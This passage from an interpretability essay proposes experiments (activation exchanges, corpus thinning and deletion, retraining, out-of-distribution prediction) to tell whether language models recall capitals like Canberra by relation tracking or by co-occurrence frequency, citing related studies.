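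A second exchange would test the mixed explanation. Palau's capital is Ngerulmud, but its best-known town is Koror, and few texts mention either. If the model answers "Koror" when asked for Palau's capital, the researchers could copy in the relation state from the question about Canada. If the answer becomes "Ngerulmud", the state was too weak in the original run. If it stays "Koror", either the later layers make little use of the state for Palau or the model never learned the fact. Asking the model which country has Ngerulmud as its capital would help distinguish these two possibilities.

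Switching components off is less informative, partly because parallel mechanisms can hide each other's effects. The effect on familiar inputs can also be a poor guide to the effect on unfamiliar ones. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, made every attention head in their small models spread its attention evenly. Accuracy on familiar inputs fell by only 0.6% on average, while accuracy on unfamiliar ones changed substantially, and the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). Researchers testing the claim should therefore intervene on the unusual questions as well as the ordinary ones.

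### Predicting answers to unfamiliar questions

Two explanations can both fit the results of repeated tests on familiar questions. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a translation system that might represent gender directly or infer it from a person's profession. Both explanations were reproducible, and only tests on unfamiliar inputs, where their predictions differed, could decide between them. In the capital-city study, the researchers would write down each explanation's predictions before asking about new countries, asking in new languages, or replacing the country's name with a description.

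Li and colleagues tested how well such predictions can be made from a model's internals. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Two rules gave the same answer on every training string. One checked for equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other checked that the brackets were properly nested. The string "())(" separates the rules because it has two of each bracket but they are not properly nested. On such strings, some models followed the first rule and others the second, as language models that agree on Paris might disagree on Canberra.

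Some attention heads marked the places where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones. Models whose heads did this on familiar strings usually applied the nesting rule to unfamiliar ones, so the researchers could predict which rule a model would apply without testing it on unfamiliar strings. A similar result held for 79 models that turned English statements into questions.

The prediction was often right, even though some of the attention patterns it was based on made models less likely to follow the nesting rule. Removing the patterns of one type of head made models follow the rule less, as expected, but removing those of another type made them follow it more. An internal pattern can therefore reliably predict what a model will do without causing it, so the capital-city study needs both the prediction and the exchange.

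Some one-layer models also classified unfamiliar strings by their first bracket alone. They can't have relied on that rule for familiar strings, which they classified almost perfectly. A model could likewise answer well about familiar countries but rely on association for unfamiliar ones.

In larger models, internal states known to affect a model's answers have been good predictors of whether it will answer new questions correctly. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and five tasks, from choosing between names to multiple-choice exams. Their best method takes a state that affects the model's answers to familiar questions, copies it from a new question into runs that the model gets right, and checks whether the outputs change as expected. If they do, the method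 predicts that the model will answer the new question correctly.

On unfamiliar inputs, the method's average AUC was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. AUC here measures how well a method tells correct answers from incorrect ones. The method did best on eight of ten kinds of change. When Huang and colleagues used names from another language in the name task, its AUC was 0.997, compared with 0.767 for the model's own confidence.

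The method's advantage over confidence was smaller on some tests of knowledge, which are closer to questions about capital cities. On factual questions in another language, it scored 0.939 against 0.908 for confidence. On familiar exam questions, confidence did slightly better (0.810 against 0.785). Huang and colleagues attribute this to how little anyone knows about the mechanisms behind such answers. Their method also predicts only whether an answer is right, whereas a test of association has to predict which wrong answer the model will give, such as Sydney rather than Melbourne.

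*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a competition on a similar question about the strongest open mathematical models. Entrants receive an olympiad problem and a model that solved it, and must judge whether the model would also solve altered versions, for instance with different numbers. The organisers planned to use 180 problems, half of them previously unpublished.

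The organisers tried two simple methods on a model with 8 billion parameters. A probe on its activations was right 58.4% of the time (±7.5 points), when guessing would give 50%. A method based on the model's uncertainty while it reasoned did better, at 69.2% (±10.1 points), but measuring uncertainty doesn't identify a mechanism. According to the schedule on the competition's website, the Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, entries closed on 25 October 2026, with a workshop to follow on 11 December. Even a perfect entry would leave part of the critics' claim open, since a reliable rule about symbols could also keep working when the numbers change.

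### Removing sentences and retraining

Frequent facts may also be simpler or more clearly worded, so the researchers need to change the counts themselves. For each chosen country, they would train a model on several versions of the corpus:

- *Reversed ratio.* They delete passages that mention Australia with Sydney or Melbourne, but not Canberra, capitals or government, until Canberra has the highest count of the three. With the invented numbers, Sydney has to lose more than 600,000 passages and Melbourne more than 400,000.
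- *Thinned text.* They keep one in ten of the passages that mention Australia with any of its cities. Canberra then has 30,000 and Sydney 90,000, so the ratio stays the same.
- *Missing capital.* They delete every sentence that mentions Canberra, to check where the model's knowledge came from.
- *Random deletion.* They delete the same amount of text about other things.

Thinning is the best test of the mixed explanation. Both association rules depend on which city is ahead, and thinning doesn't change that. But if frequency determines how strongly the model uses the relation, thinning should make the model's answers less reliable.

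Oji and colleagues' results show how carefully the researchers must choose what to delete. They took a 572-million-parameter model trained on English and trained it further on about 60 billion tokens of Persian. They then asked it about the 500 facts in Persian, with the difficult options:

| Persian training text | Text removed | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | none | 46.6% |
| Without sentences that name both subject and answer | 0.61% | 40.0% |
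| Without any sentence that names the subject | 8.50% | 32.4% |
| Without random sentences that name neither | 7.79% | 47.2% |

Before any Persian training, the English model scored 26.0%. Deleting the sentences that contained both names left much of the knowledge in place, perhaps because neighbouring sentences still connected the two names. Deleting text at random did no harm, so the loss of text can't explain the larger drop. Replacing the deleted sentences with neutral ones about the same subject lowered accuracy further, to 28.0%, so replacement isn't a harmless substitute for deletion.

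The researchers could avoid the problem of leftover clues by adding texts about an invented country. They could then set how many sentences state its capital independently of how many mention another of its cities. According to *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024), models fine-tuned on plain statements of new facts tend to learn which names go together rather than the fact. Some of the added sentences should therefore name several cities and make clear which one is the capital.

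An experiment that takes far fewer resources could come first. In *Perturbation*, Rozner and Shain (2026) trained models on a single altered example and measured which other predictions changed. They studied grammar and word senses, such as the two uses of "-er" in "teacher" and "taller". Altering an example of one use mainly changed predictions for other examples of that use. The method's scores for separating the two uses were 0.74 to 0.89 in five trained models and about 0.5, which is chance, in untrained ones.

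For capitals, the researchers could train a model for a few steps to complete "The capital of Australia is" with "Perth". If the model tracks the relation between a country and its capital, "Perth" should also become more likely after "The Australian parliament meets in", with a much smaller increase after "The largest city in Australia is". If the model's rule is tied to the original wording, neither probability should change much.

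### What each explanation predicts

| Step | Plain association | Cued association | Relation tracking | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital of Australia is" | Sydney | Canberra | Canberra | Canberra |
| "The Australian parliament meets in" | Sydney | Sydney | Canberra | Canberra |
| "The capital of Australia's most populous state is" | Sydney | Canberra | Sydney | Sydney |
| Errors across countries | Wherever the rival has the higher count | Wherever the rival has the higher count near "capital" | Unrelated to counts | More common where texts rarely mention the capital |
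| Copying the relation from "Canada's seat of government is" into "The largest city in Australia is" | Still Sydney | Still Sydney | Canberra | Canberra, but a weaker effect for rare countries |
| Retraining with the ratio reversed | Answers change to the capital | No change if the question contains "capital" | No change | Small improvement, mostly for rare countries |
| Retraining on thinned text | No change | No change | No change while the model can still learn the fact | More errors and a weaker effect of copying |
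| New countries and wordings | Errors still follow the counts | Fails when the cue misleads | As accurate as before | Accuracy depends on the country's frequency |

No single row is enough to decide among the four explanations. The first row can't distinguish three of them from one another, and the second depends on which cues a critic allows. The thinned text separates the mixed explanation from relation tracking only if the model still knows the fact. A model that had forgotten Canberra would also make more errors, but exchanges and reversed questions would then show no sign that it knew the fact.

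### How much the explanation leaves out

An explanation can predict a model's top answer and still miss most of what the model does. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation as a simpler stand-in for the model. Researchers should declare which questions they will use the stand-in to answer, then report its remaining error and their uncertainty about that error.

For capitals, the stand-in would be the equation for D, extended to several cities. The researchers would estimate its numbers on one set of countries and use it to predict the model's probabilities on another. If p is the model's set of probabilities for a question, q the explanation's and u an equal probability for every city, the share left out is

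U = Σ KL(p‖q) / Σ KL(p‖u),

where both sums run over all the questions and KL(p‖q) is the average of ln(p/q), weighted by p. A perfect explanation gives 0, and one no better than equal probabilities gives 1.

Suppose the model gives Canberra a probability of 0.80, Sydney 0.15 and Melbourne 0.05 (again invented numbers). An explanation that predicts 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 leaves 19% unexplained (U = 0.19). One based on plain association that predicts 0.20, 0.60 and 0.20 has U = 1.71, which is worse than giving all three cities equal probabilities. The researchers should report U separately for frequent and rare countries, since a good average could hide a failure on the rare ones.

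Two explanations may still fit the results equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* identifies two causes of such ties, which need different remedies. If the data are too limited to choose between explanations, researchers should restrict which ones they allow, for example by favouring simpler ones. If the network contains several mechanisms that could each produce the behaviour alone, they need more targeted interventions. A test using capital cities could have both problems, because there are few suitable countries and the association often supports the right answer.

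### Practical limits

The companies behind the strongest models don't publish their training text, so nobody outside can count how often "Canberra" and "Sydney" appear in it. Open corpora offer a rough substitute, but a company's selection and repetition of documents can change the relevant ratios. A model's own activations aren't a reliable source for these counts, since Merullo and colleagues could barely estimate co-occurrences from them.

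Retraining takes the most computation. One of Oji's training runs took about 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations, by the usual rule of thumb of six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens takes about 360 times as many. Testing four versions of the corpus, with five runs each to allow for random variation, would require 20 such runs. Repeating only a late stretch of training takes far less computation, but by then the model has already been trained on text about Australia. Using invented countries avoids this problem because no earlier text mentions them.

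Later training complicates the comparison for chatbots. People's ratings could strengthen the model's use of the relation or teach it that "Canberra" is the answer people want, and neither effect appears in the corpus counts. The researchers would therefore have to run the questions and exchanges separately on the base model and the chatbot. None of these steps would show whether "Canberra" refers to the city, which on some accounts depends on history outside the network.

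Results from small models may not carry over to larger ones. Yu and colleagues tested Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. As the models grew, they began to favour the memorised capital, first for frequently mentioned countries and then for rarer ones. If that trend continues, a much larger model may recall every national capital so reliably that frequency no longer makes a visible difference. The same test would then need rarer facts, such as the administrative centres of small districts, where the model could still answer with a better-known town nearby.
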